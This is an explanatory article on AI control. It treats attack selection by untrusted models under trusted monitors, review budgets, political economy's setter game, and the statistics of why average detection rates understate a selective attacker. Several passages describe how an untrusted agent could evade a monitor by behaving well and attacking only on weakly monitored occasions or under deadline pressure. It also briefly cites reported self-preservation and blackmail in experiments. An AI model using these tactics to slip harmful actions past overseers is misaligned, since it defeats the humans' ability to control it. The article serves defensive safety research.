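# Attack selection by untrusted AI models under trusted monitors

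## What are an untrusted model and a trusted monitor?

An untrusted model is a capable AI model whose developer cannot assume its aims are harmless. A trusted monitor is a second model, usually a weaker one, that checks what the first model proposes to do. The developer assumes that the monitor will not work against the developer. Researchers study the pair as part of AI control, a young field that looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if some have harmful aims.

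The arrangement suits agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and send messages as well as answer questions. The untrusted model proposes an action, the monitor reads it, and the developer's rule determines whether it goes through or is held back. The monitor and the people who set its rule are together the veto-holder, because they can accept or refuse a proposal but cannot write their own. Political economists call this division of powers between a proposer and a veto-holder a setter game.

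A proposer with harmful aims can do honest work on thousands of tasks and propose an attack only where it predicts the monitor will miss it. An attack is a deliberately harmful action that looks like ordinary work, and choosing when to attack in this way is called attack selection.

### Why developers use models they cannot vouch for

Developers usually use an untrusted model because it is more capable. The strongest model writes better code and finishes longer tasks than older models whose behaviour the developer knows well. But it is hard to be sure that the strongest model is trustworthy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviour training will produce. It describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent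 ignored it and went to the old spot. Testing before release does not remove the doubt, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

A weaker model is easier to trust, partly because it is weak. Working against overseers without being detected takes planning and technical skill, sustained over many steps. A model that plainly lacks those abilities would make a poor saboteur whatever its aims. "Trusted" therefore means only that the developer does not expect the monitor to help the untrusted model. The monitor can still misread a program or overlook a harmful line. A stronger monitor would make fewer of these mistakes, but the developer would have similar doubts about its aims as about the untrusted model's, and identical doubts if the monitor were a copy of that model.

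Having people check every action is unworkable once agents carry out long chains of them, according to Casper and Mindermann (2026) in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe users of its coding agent who click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Bengio and colleagues add that people tend to trust an AI system more than it has earned, and that some decisions come too fast for a person to take part.

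Casper and Mindermann themselves raise an objection to this whole approach. Methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems are useful for safety, but a developer can also use them to push capabilities past the point where people could reliably monitor the result. A monitor may then enable the deployment whose risk it is meant to reduce.

### How far AI already oversees AI

Casper and Mindermann, whose report draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe monitoring and intervention tools as "nearly ubiquitous" among frontier (most advanced) systems, though developers apply them with varying rigour. Frontier developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company, including in safety evaluations. Casper and Mindermann report that in 2026 developers use their internal models across the whole organisation, including to develop new models. These are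 expert judgements, and quantitative measures are scarce. Even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research still need developing, according to the report.

The experts are less confident about how well all this works. Bengio and colleagues find that monitoring during deployment is versatile and prevents many kinds of unintentional harm, but is less dependable against attacks optimised to defeat it. They see limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across real uses, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. They call the field of AI control "nascent".

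Casper and Mindermann point out that nobody has verified that AI overseers are themselves aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. Staff who hand oversight to AI also find it harder to tell whether the oversight is working. One open research problem in their report is how to monitor "untrusted smarter systems" with a combination of humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems", the arrangement described above.

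The two reports agree closely, but their agreement is less independent than it looks. Casper belongs to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Mindermann advised its chair, Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also sits on the Singapore report's steering committee.

### One coding task, from proposal to decision

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix the program that sends its monthly invoices. The agent reads the code, finds that the program rounds tax incorrectly, and proposes changing twelve lines. Before the change takes effect, the monitor receives the company's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed lines. It returns a suspicion score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the action is to be harmful. The developer has set a threshold of 0.60, and any action that scores higher must be examined before it can take effect. The change scores 0.04, so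 it goes through.

The agent then proposes a command that deletes a folder of old invoices, and notes that the tests no longer need them. The command scores 0.71, and the system holds it back and sends it to a reviewer, who finds that the folder contains only test copies and lets the deletion run. If the reviewer had refused, the folder would have stayed where it was. The fallback outcome is what happens after a refusal. Here it does almost no harm, but when the agent is repairing a security hole, a refusal leaves the hole open.

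The developer needs the monitor's scores to rank harmful actions mostly above honest ones. The score of 0.71 need not mean that 71 in every 100 actions with that score are harmful, and few monitors have scored enough real attacks for anyone to check whether it does.

Working products follow the same sequence. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call, a request by the agent to use a program or run a command, before it takes effect. The classifier looks for mass deletion of files, leaks of sensitive data and malicious code. Actions it rates as safe proceed without human review. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whichever model is doing the coding, so a weaker model can check a stronger one.

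### False alarms and the review budget

The deletion of the test copies was a false alarm, meaning an honest action that scored above the threshold. False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be because somebody has to deal with them.

Take 10,000 honest actions and a team of reviewers with time to examine 2% of them. The review budget is then 200 actions. To stay within it, the developer sorts a sample of ordinary past work by suspicion score and sets the threshold at the point where only 2% of the sample lies above. In symbols, with score *s* and threshold *t*:

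- false-alarm rate = share of honest actions with *s* > *t*
- pass rate = share of attacks with *s* ≤ *t*

A lower *t* reduces the pass rate and raises the false-alarm rate. The developer wants both rates to be low, but the budget fixes the false-alarm rate at 2%, which determines *t* and therefore the pass rate. A larger team improves this tradeoff, and so does a better monitor, which separates the two groups of scores more widely.

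Lowering the monitor's threshold has limited benefit unless the developer also adds reviewers. Suppose 200 honest actions score above 0.60, 700 score above 0.40, and a single attack scores 0.50, while reviewers have time to examine 200 actions. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 causes the monitor to flag the attack, but along with 700 honest actions. If reviewers start with the highest scores, they never reach the attack. If they choose at random, they have a slightly under 30% chance of examining it, but they skip many actions with higher scores. The developer could instead automatically block every action that scores above 0.40, which would stop both the attack and 700 honest actions.

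The reviewers' task is even harder when attacks are rare. If there are ten attacks among the 10,000 honest actions and the monitor flags eight of them, the reviewers receive 208 cases, of which only one in 26 is an attack. A reviewer who has just cleared 25 harmless commands is in the same position as Anthropic's users with their approval button. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes how poorly calibrated monitoring can either overwhelm the people who operate it or miss critical failures. It also says that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

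Claude Code's Auto mode uses a fast filter, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. Claude Almanac reports that the filter alone wrongly flags about 8.5% of real traffic. For both stages together, BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real internal requests. The same tests included 52 "over-eager" actions, of which the system missed nine (17%). With so small a sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Over-eager actions also differ from attacks by a model that is trying to get past the check.

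Even a 2% false-alarm rate is far too high at the scale of a large developer, because it would produce 200,000 false alarms in ten million sessions. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them, or at most one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered an alert of the highest severity. The low number of alerts does not measure how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. OpenAI's evidence about missed sessions is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees could not have reported harmful sessions they did not notice.

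### What to do with a suspicious action

A flagged action leaves the developer with three main responses:

- **Stop it.** The action does not run and the fallback outcome stands. This is safe wherever the fallback is harmless, and it loses the work if the alarm was false.
- **Ask again.** The developer requests another proposal from the same model and checks that one instead. Researchers call this resampling.
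- **Hand it over.** A person or a trusted model takes the decision, or does the task in the untrusted model's place. This is deferral, and it uses up the reviewers' time or accepts weaker work.

Real systems combine blocking with human approval. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to try a different approach, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking the user for approval, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

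All of this assumes that the monitor checks an action before it happens. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor reviews sessions afterwards, and that faster processing might one day allow checks in advance. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can prompt a repair but cannot block them, and Partnership on AI lists money transfers, deleted data and sent messages among the actions that are irreversible.

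### Harmful intent as an assumption, and the choice of occasion

Researchers assume for the analysis that the untrusted model wants to do harm, but this is not a finding about the models now in use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of escaping human control, and found the evidence too limited to predict how today's tendencies would develop. By July, Casper and Mindermann cited growing evidence of behaviour that undermines control, such as attempts at self-preservation and blackmail, though it appeared in controlled experiments under specific circumstances.

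Analysts treat an untrusted model as an adversary for the same reason a bank requires two people to open its vault, even if it doesn't suspect any clerk of being a thief. A safeguard that holds against a determined adversary will also hold against most accidents, and analysts do not have to determine the model's actual goals. If the model is harmless, some of the precautions will have been excessive. The monitor's trustworthiness is also an assumption, and if it is false, the review budget and the threshold offer little protection.

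A proposer that intends harm can improve its chances by making an attack harder to recognise or by choosing a better occasion for the same attack. Attack selection covers only the choice of occasion. It is like an embezzler handing in a clumsy receipt while the careful auditor is on holiday, rather than forging a more convincing one.

The distinction between disguise and selection matters for both remedies and measurement. The natural remedy for disguise is a monitor that reads code more carefully. To counter selection, the developer can also change which occasions receive a close check, how predictable the checks are, and what follows a refusal. When testers count how many of a fixed set of harmful actions the monitor catches, they learn how well it recognises those actions on occasions the testers chose. In deployment, the proposer chooses the occasions, and it can benefit from this without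 any skill at disguise if some occasions are easier than others and it can tell which.

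## What does the right to propose gain when someone else can refuse?

A proposer can gain even if it hides nothing and can act only once. Political economists worked out how in the 1970s, while studying American towns' votes on school and road budgets. Until then, they had mostly assumed that majority voting delivers what the median voter wants, which is the level of spending that half the electorate would raise and half would lower. A candidate who promises too much loses to a rival who promises an amount closer to the middle.

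Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that in many budget votes, a school board or highway department writes one proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. Nobody else can put a smaller budget on the ballot, so the median voter cannot insist on the budget she prefers.

### The 1978 model

Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter and assume that it wants the largest budget that will pass. Its motives may be sincere, as when a school superintendent believes that every extra dollar helps the children. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level in either direction. The setter knows what all the voters want, and there is a single vote. If the proposal loses, spending goes to a fallback that the law sets in advance and the setter cannot change.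 In some places the fallback is zero, and in others it is last year's budget.

Each voter chooses between the proposed budget and the fallback, so she can't vote for her ideal budget. The setter therefore looks for the largest budget that at least half the voters find no worse than the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that a worse fallback lets the setter pass a larger budget. Suppose a voter would approve $50 million when the fallback is $20 million. Her ideal budget must be above $20 million, or she would not prefer the larger figure. If the fallback drops to $10 million, it is even further from what she wants, so she still votes yes. The setter keeps every vote it had and may gain votes from people who prefer $20 million to $50 million but prefer $50 million to $10 million. Lowering the fallback therefore never reduces the budget that passes, and usually increases it. The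 result holds as long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal. Once the fallback reaches that ideal, no majority wants to spend more, and the setter gains nothing from its right to propose.

They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge, which it must demolish to build the new one. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. But when the department controls the proposal, a worse old bridge lets it win approval for a more expensive replacement. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a replacement so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

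### The formula for one veto-holder

The size of the gain is easiest to see when one person holds the veto, as a president does over bills from Congress. Call her ideal level of spending *v* and the fallback *q*, with *q* below *v*. Suppose she minds overspending and underspending equally, so that her dissatisfaction with a budget *x* is its distance from *v*. Refusing leaves her at a distance of *v* − *q*. She accepts any larger budget that is no further away than that:

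*x* − *v* ≤ *v* − *q*, which gives *x* ≤ 2*v* − *q*

She accepts everything from *q* up to 2*v* − *q*, and a setter that wants as much as possible proposes the top of that range. If her ideal is 30, the results are:

| Fallback *q* | Largest budget she accepts | Excess over her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |

Every dollar taken off the fallback adds a dollar to the budget. If the veto-holder wants a budget of 30 and the fallback is 0, the setter can get 60, which leaves the veto-holder no better off than refusing because 60 and 0 are equally far from 30. If the fallback is 30, the setter gets nothing beyond it. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, derives the same range for a majority vote with a fallback of zero, and notes that the election is then really a game between the setter and the median voter.

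The formula also explains a result that Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse". If a town lets its school board spend 20 without a vote and requires approval for anything more, the board gets 40. If the town then tries to tighten control by requiring approval for every dollar, the fallback drops to zero and the board gets 60. Romer and Rosenthal had the same worry about zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their whole budgets every five years. No majority would let an essential programme's budget go to zero, so its agency could use the threat of zero to ask for more. They thought this most likely if the reform overloaded congressional committees with reviews and made them lax.

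The factor of two assumes that the veto-holder minds overspending and underspending equally. If she minds overspending twice as much, then with an ideal of 30 and a fallback of 0 she accepts at most 45. A worse fallback still helps the setter, but by less. Even if she minds both equally, a setter that wants no more than 50 will propose 50 whether the fallback is 0 or 10, so the town gains nothing by raising its fallback from 0 to 10.

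The setter also needs to know *v*. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) study a proposer who is unsure of *v* and must weigh a larger demand against the risk of a veto. Their game reduces to Romer and Rosenthal's when *v* is common knowledge.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts offered a natural test. They could levy a certain amount without asking voters, but needed a referendum to spend more. In Romer and Rosenthal's slightly simplified description, this fallback amount was a base tied to the district's 1916 spending, plus 6% a year. By 1971 each base had grown about 25 times, but many districts had started with so little that their fallback was still zero. Superintendents could not change what their predecessors had spent in 1916, so they probably did not cause any link between the fallback and the budget.

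Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Failed referenda had closed schools for several months in some districts. The researchers estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Proposals were 14.3% higher in districts whose fallback budget was just below that amount than in those where it was just above. Given the standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

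Under the formula, the proposed budget should fall as the fallback rises, but above the line, a 10% higher fallback went with a nearly 2% higher proposal. Ladha and colleagues had not predicted a direction, because a setter unsure of turnout might raise or lower the proposal. Still, the Oregon data are better evidence that the threat of closure works than that setters cut the proposed budget by a dollar for each dollar added to the fallback.

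Voters also underestimated the fallback. Districts would have kept an average of $229 per student in state aid after a failed vote, but Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters behaved as if this money did not exist. The average voter therefore saw a fallback of about $258 per student when it was really about $487. If voters had known about the aid, they would have seen a fallback above the closure line in nearly every district. Superintendents benefited because voters overestimated the threat of closure.

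Superintendents also misjudged what voters would accept. A setter that knew this exactly would win every vote narrowly, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt, while 25 needed a second vote, 13 a third and four a fourth. By the estimates, asking for $50 per student too much cut the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%. The superintendents also seem to have learned little from defeat. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. All 42 eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout among supporters rose, and some opponents changed their minds, as school closure came nearer.

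Districts that spent little in 1916 may differ from the rest in ways that also affect school budgets today, so comparing districts is not conclusive. A change in the law provided a better test because it improved the fallback for districts that had previously faced a low one. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon's "safety net" let a district that lost its referendum spend at least as much as the year before, without adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that, as the theory predicts, the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

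Romer and Rosenthal contributed to most of this research, so independent work is especially useful. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon referenda from 1981 to 1986 and also found that large districts used low fallbacks and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. But they found that large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas the earlier study by Ladha and colleagues found that the aid added to spending and left local taxes unchanged. The evidence that voters overlooked the aid is therefore weaker than the evidence that the threat of closure worked.

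The setter's power also varies between places with similar rules. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined data from 544 New York school districts for 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

### Setters in the laboratory

Laboratory experimenters can choose the fallback and pay people according to the outcome, so they have to guess much less about what voters want. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1984) gave one member of a small committee the sole right to propose. In the strictest version, that member could make only one offer, and a fixed fallback took effect if the others voted it down. The proposer knew what every outcome would pay each member, while the voters knew only their own payments.

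When anyone could make proposals, committees often settled on the median outcome. With a single proposer, outcomes moved in the proposer's favour, but not as far as the theory predicts. Proposers offered the others significantly more than the minimum needed to beat the fallback. Eavey and Miller concluded that a monopoly on proposals lets its holder bargain with the voters but not impose an outcome on them.

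It is hard to tell from the experiment why proposers held back. Committee members could discuss and haggle at length, so a persuasive voter or a timid proposer could change the result. They also had no chance to gain experience of the game. Proposers did no better when they were limited to one offer than when they could make more, although the one-offer limit should make their threat to walk away more convincing. Palfrey knew of nobody who had repeated the experiment with current standard methods.

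In *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes*, Lupia (1994) ran 160 elections with students at the California Institute of Technology. Voters and setters had ideal points on a line from 0 to 999, and their pay depended on how close the result came to their own point. In a quarter of the elections, the voters saw the proposal before they voted, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Palfrey reads the results as confirming the earlier pattern, in which setters exploited their position but gained less than the theory allows.

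Later experiments on group bargaining give mixed evidence on how durable this shortfall is. In an experiment reported in *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection*, people competed for the right to propose, and the winner then took significantly less than theory predicts. *Communication in multilateral bargaining* describes the same underuse of proposal power in almost 25 years of experiments, but finds that proposers' shares rise very close to the theoretical figure when participants can talk before the proposal.

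Conversation does not always favour the proposer, since Eavey and Miller's committees could also talk and their proposers still fell short. In group bargaining, a proposer often needs only some of the votes and can play members off against each other, which a proposer facing a single veto-holder cannot do. Even so, designing a safeguard that relies on proposers restraining themselves would be risky, because some of the restraint in these experiments may come from a sense of fairness that an AI model with harmful aims may not share.

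### How a costly refusal weakens a setter

Palfrey compares the setter game with the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Many people refuse small shares, although a responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar. Proposers who expect a refusal make larger offers.

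The same logic applies to the budget example, where the veto-holder's ideal is 30 and the fallback is 0. Suppose she refuses any offer that does not leave her at least 10 better off than the fallback. Her upper limit then drops from 60 to 50. If the setter proposes 55, she refuses and ends up 5 worse off, because 55 is 25 away from her ideal and 0 is 30 away. The setter loses 55, much more than she does, so it does better to propose 50 than to test whether she will refuse more.

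This works only if the setter expects her to refuse. If it thinks she will give in, it will propose nearly 60, and accepting will be her best choice. She needs a temper, a reputation or a rule that she cannot change once the proposal arrives. Economists use the term *commitment* for fixing such a rule in advance and keeping to it even when breaking it would benefit her.

Lupia found the effect of reputation by accident. He meant each election in his first three experiments to stand alone, but voters learned the result and their own payoff after every election and could use this information to punish a greedy setter later. Counting only elections in which voters could not see the proposal, setters in these experiments asked for their own ideal outcome in 19 of 68 cases. For the fourth experiment, Lupia withheld the voters' payoffs until the end of each session and the election results until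 the end of the experiment. The setter then asked for their ideal outcome in 13 of 14 cases. However, each experiment had only one setter, so this comparison is between three people and one. The setter in the fourth experiment also knew more about what the voters wanted.

### An untrusted model as the setter

When the setter is an untrusted model, the fallback is losing the work it would have done. The risk that overseers accept to get that work done corresponds to the oversized budget. For example, an agent repairing a company's invoicing program might ask for access to the whole customer database. If the invoices can wait a week, the company will probably refuse and look for a narrower solution. If they must go out tonight, it may agree, even though everyone can see that the request is too broad.

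Some simple arithmetic shows how much difference this can make. Let *L* be the value of the work lost when overseers refuse an honest action, *H* the damage from an attack they let through, and *p* the probability that the action is an attack. Accepting has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Accepting is the cheaper choice as long as:

*p* ≤ *L* / (*L* + *H*)

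If an attack would do $99,000 of damage and a refusal would lose $1,000 of work, overseers should accept a risk of up to 1%. If a deadline raises the value of the same work to $11,000, they should accept up to 10%, because refusing now costs more, even though the monitor's accuracy hasn't changed.

In Oregon, the law set the fallback and the superintendent could not change it. An untrusted model that chooses when to attack can also choose its fallback. It can behave well while refusing its proposals would do little harm, and wait to attack until there is an outage, a deadline or an urgent security repair. Attack selection can therefore exploit the overseers' needs as well as the kinds of attack the monitor is likely to miss.

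In Oregon's school budget votes, the setter's advantage was clearest where a refusal would close the schools. This suggests that developers should worry most about tasks where a refusal stops an essential service altogether. They should also check how much harm a refusal would do. Overseers who overestimate that harm, like voters who forget about state aid, will accept proposals that they could refuse without serious harm.

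Romer and Rosenthal's warning about zero-base budgeting also applies to penalties that sound strict. Suppose a developer ends the agent's whole session and discards a day's work after one flagged action. Busy reviewers will be more reluctant to refuse, because each refusal loses more work. A rule that blocks only the flagged action gives them less reason to be lenient. Oregon's safety net went further by guaranteeing a tolerable outcome after a refusal, as would a trusted model that can do the task less well.

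Competition between proposers is another possible remedy, since the setter's power comes from having no rival. However, *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987) found in three-person committee experiments that simply duplicating the proposing bureau was not enough. A second copy of the same untrusted model seems like that kind of duplicate, because both copies may have the same goals.

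### Where the comparison breaks down

The setter model is simple because it assumes a lot. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, writes that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. To predict an outcome, an analyst must specify what the setter and the voters want, the rules, how voters decide, and what each side knows. Monitoring an AI model differs from a school referendum on several of these points.

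Voters in the 1978 model know what they are voting on. They accept a budget of 60, though they know it is too large, because they need the schools to open. A monitor, by contrast, may let an attack through because it misclassifies the attack as ordinary work. If the overseers had understood the action, they would usually have refused it whatever the fallback was.

A setter who asks for more than 2*v* − *q* loses the vote because the voters can see the excess. If they cannot see what the proposal contains, its contents cannot affect how they vote, and the setter may as well ask for everything it wants. In Lupia's experiments, voters chose the option that was better for them 95% of the time when they could see the proposal, but only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, when they could neither see it nor learn anything from the setter's behaviour.

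In another set of elections, voters did not see the proposal, but everyone knew that the setter had to pay 20 units of experimental money to make one. Voters could infer that a setter who paid wanted a substantial change, and they chose correctly 85% of the time. A fee of 10 units made no difference to their accuracy. An agent usually loses almost nothing by making a proposal, so the monitor can infer very little from the fact that it has made one.

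A voter compares each proposal with the fallback, which is what happens if the proposal is refused, whereas a monitored system only compares a suspicion score with a threshold. The fallback affects the system's decision only through the people who chose the threshold, and they usually chose it for thousands of actions. If the threshold is 0.60, the system refuses an action that scores 0.71 even if the work is urgent.

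A fixed threshold commits overseers to refusing any action that scores above it, even when they are impatient. But a proposer can get any action that scores below the threshold accepted, whether or not it benefits the overseers, and an extremely harmful action may score lower than a harmless one that looks odd. The protection also ends wherever people can overrule the monitor. For example, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after repeated blocks, which returns the decision to someone who wants the work finished.

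Romer and Rosenthal analyse a single vote, whereas an AI agent makes proposals repeatedly. Repetition can help the veto-holder. Lupia's voters could punish a greedy setter, but only because they soon learned their payoff from each result. Overseers who never discover an attack can't punish it, so they are closer to the voters in the fourth experiment, who learned their payoffs too late to react and whose setter almost always proposed its ideal outcome.

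Over repeated proposals, an untrusted model also needs less from the veto-holder than a superintendent does. The superintendent must win approval for every year's budget, and winning a hundred trivial votes doesn't make up for losing one of these. The model can submit honest work for months, accept any refusals, and still do serious harm with a single action that gets through.

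## Why does a high average detection rate not limit a proposer that can choose?

When an untrusted model attacks only rarely, the developer needs to know how often those attacks would get past the monitor. The average detection rate from a standard test shows this for a proposer that attacks at random, but a proposer that can tell when the monitor is likely to miss an attack will get a larger share of its attacks through.

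### One monitor, four ways to attack

Suppose an agent will carry out 1,000 tasks, and each task is one occasion on which it could attack. The threshold and the false-alarm rate stay the same throughout. On 980 occasions, the monitor would miss 3% of attacks. On the other 20, the weak occasions, it would miss 80%. The average pass rate is:

(980 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.80) / 1,000 = 4.54%

The developer could truthfully report that the monitor catches more than 95% of attacks. But the pass rate depends on where the proposer attacks:

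| Occasions attacked | Weak occasions among them | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 4.5% |
| 40 at random | 0.8 on average | 4.5% |
| 40, chosen with some skill | 15 | 31.9% |
| Only the 20 weak ones | 20 | 80% |

The proposer with "some skill" is not very good at choosing. Of its 40 picks, 25 are ordinary occasions, and it overlooks five of the weak occasions. Its attacks still pass seven times as often as they would at the average detection rate.

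A developer who relies on the average can also choose the wrong improvement. Halving the misses on the 980 ordinary occasions lowers the average pass rate from 4.5% to 3.1%, but a perfect chooser still has a pass rate of 80%. Halving the misses on the 20 weak occasions lowers the average only to 3.7%, but it cuts the perfect chooser's pass rate to 40%. A monitor that misses 8% of attacks on every occasion has a worse average than one that misses 4.5% on average, but no choice of occasions can raise its pass rate above 8%.

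### The covariance formula

Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that an attack passes on occasion *x*, and *s*(*x*) the chance that the proposer picks *x*. Write E[·] for the average over all occasions. With *N* occasions, the expected number of attacks is *N* × E[*s*], and the expected number that pass is *N* × E[*ms*]. Dividing the second by the first gives:

pass rate under selection = E[*ms*] / E[*s*]

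The covariance of *m* and *s* is defined as E[*ms*] − E[*m*]E[*s*]. It is positive when the proposer tends to pick occasions on which attacks are more likely to pass. Replacing E[*ms*] with E[*m*]E[*s*] + Cov(*m*, *s*) gives:

pass rate under selection = E[*m*] + Cov(*m*, *s*) / E[*s*]

The first term is the average pass rate that a random test would find, and the second is the proposer's gain from choosing. For the proposer that picks 40 occasions, E[*s*] is 0.04 and the covariance is about 0.0109. Dividing the covariance by E[*s*] gives a gain of 27.3 percentage points, which raises the pass rate from 4.5% to 31.9%.

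Statisticians know this formula from the study of biased samples. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses it to calculate how far the average of a sample lies from the average of the whole population, and relates it to work from 1954. He then splits the gap into three factors. Applied to attacks, they are:

gain = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between whether an occasion is picked and its pass chance, *f* is the share of occasions picked, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the pass chance across occasions. Choosing gains nothing if the monitor is equally reliable everywhere (*σ* = 0) or if the proposer's choices are unrelated to the monitor's errors (*ρ* = 0). A proposer therefore benefits from choosing only if the monitor's errors are uneven and the proposer can predict to some extent where they are.

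The middle factor grows as the proposer becomes more selective. It is 4.9 for a proposer that attacks on 4% of occasions and 31.6 for one that attacks on 0.1%, so a correlation that looks negligible can greatly raise a rare attacker's pass rate. Suppose there are 100,000 occasions, 2% of them weak as before, and the proposer attacks on 100 of the 100,000. If 24 of its picks are weak, its pass rate is 21.5%, nearly five times the average, but the correlation between its picks and the monitor's pass chance is only 0.05.

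Even a small correlation can make a large sample much less accurate. In data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between whether people voted for Donald Trump and whether a survey recorded their answer. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random sampling protects surveys because it keeps *ρ* close to zero by design. In the same way, testers who draw occasions at random will measure an average detection rate close to the true one. The proposer, however, chooses its occasions to make *ρ* high.

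### The worst case for a given share of occasions

A developer rarely knows how well a proposer can predict the monitor's errors, but it can calculate the worst case, in which the proposer predicts them perfectly and attacks on at least a given share of occasions, *α*. The developer ranks the occasions from highest to lowest pass chance and averages the pass chance over the top share *α*. No other selection of at least that size has a higher average, because swapping in or adding occasions from further down the list can't raise it.

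Statisticians call this a tail average. Investors call it conditional value at risk and use it to estimate the average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of cases. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states the general rule that the average over any event with probability of at least *α* cannot exceed the conditional value at risk at level *α*. Estimating conditional value at risk can take about 1/*α* times as much data as estimating an ordinary average.

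For the 1,000 occasions, the worst cases are:

| Share attacked | Highest pass rate | Attacks that pass | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 2% | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 4% | 41.5% | 17 | 23 |
| 10% | 18.4% | 18 | 82 |
| 50% | 6.1% | 30 | 470 |
| 100% | 4.5% | 45 | 955 |

The numbers of attacks are rounded expected values. When *α* is 100%, the tail average is the ordinary average. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) makes this point about medical and social experiments. The proposer that picked 40 occasions and got 31.9% fell 9.6 points short of the worst case because it chose some of them badly.

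*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the tail average to check whether a model works for everyone it will serve. It estimates the worst average error over any group that makes up at least a share *α* of the population, without needing a list of groups in advance. A developer can also start with the error rate it can accept and find the smallest share for which even the worst group stays within that rate. If the developer of the example monitor can accept a 10% pass rate, that share is 22%. The monitor then meets the standard against any proposer that attacks on at least 220 of the 1,000 occasions, but may not meet it against one that attacks less often.

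The worst case also depends on what a proposer can observe. Li and colleagues define groups by a chosen set of attributes, and the result changes with the set because more detailed attributes allow smaller and more extreme groups. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they found that errors varied significantly between groups when age and race were considered together instead of separately.

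The same holds for attacks. Suppose the proposer can find a batch of 100 occasions that contains all 20 weak ones, but cannot tell which of the 100 are weak. Every pick is then a random draw from the batch, so the proposer's pass rate is at most 18.4%, however few it picks. A tail average based on each occasion's true pass chance is therefore an upper limit that a proposer with coarser information will not reach.

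### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

The same arithmetic has a benign use in selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines risk as the average of error times selection, divided by the average of selection, which is the coverage. The pass rate under selection has the same formula, with successful attacks in place of errors.

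The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. If a model's confidence reliably tracks whether it is right, its accuracy rises as it skips more of the questions it is least sure of. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to label every picture. When it could skip the pictures it was least sure of, it labelled 79% of the test pictures and was wrong on 0.9% of those.

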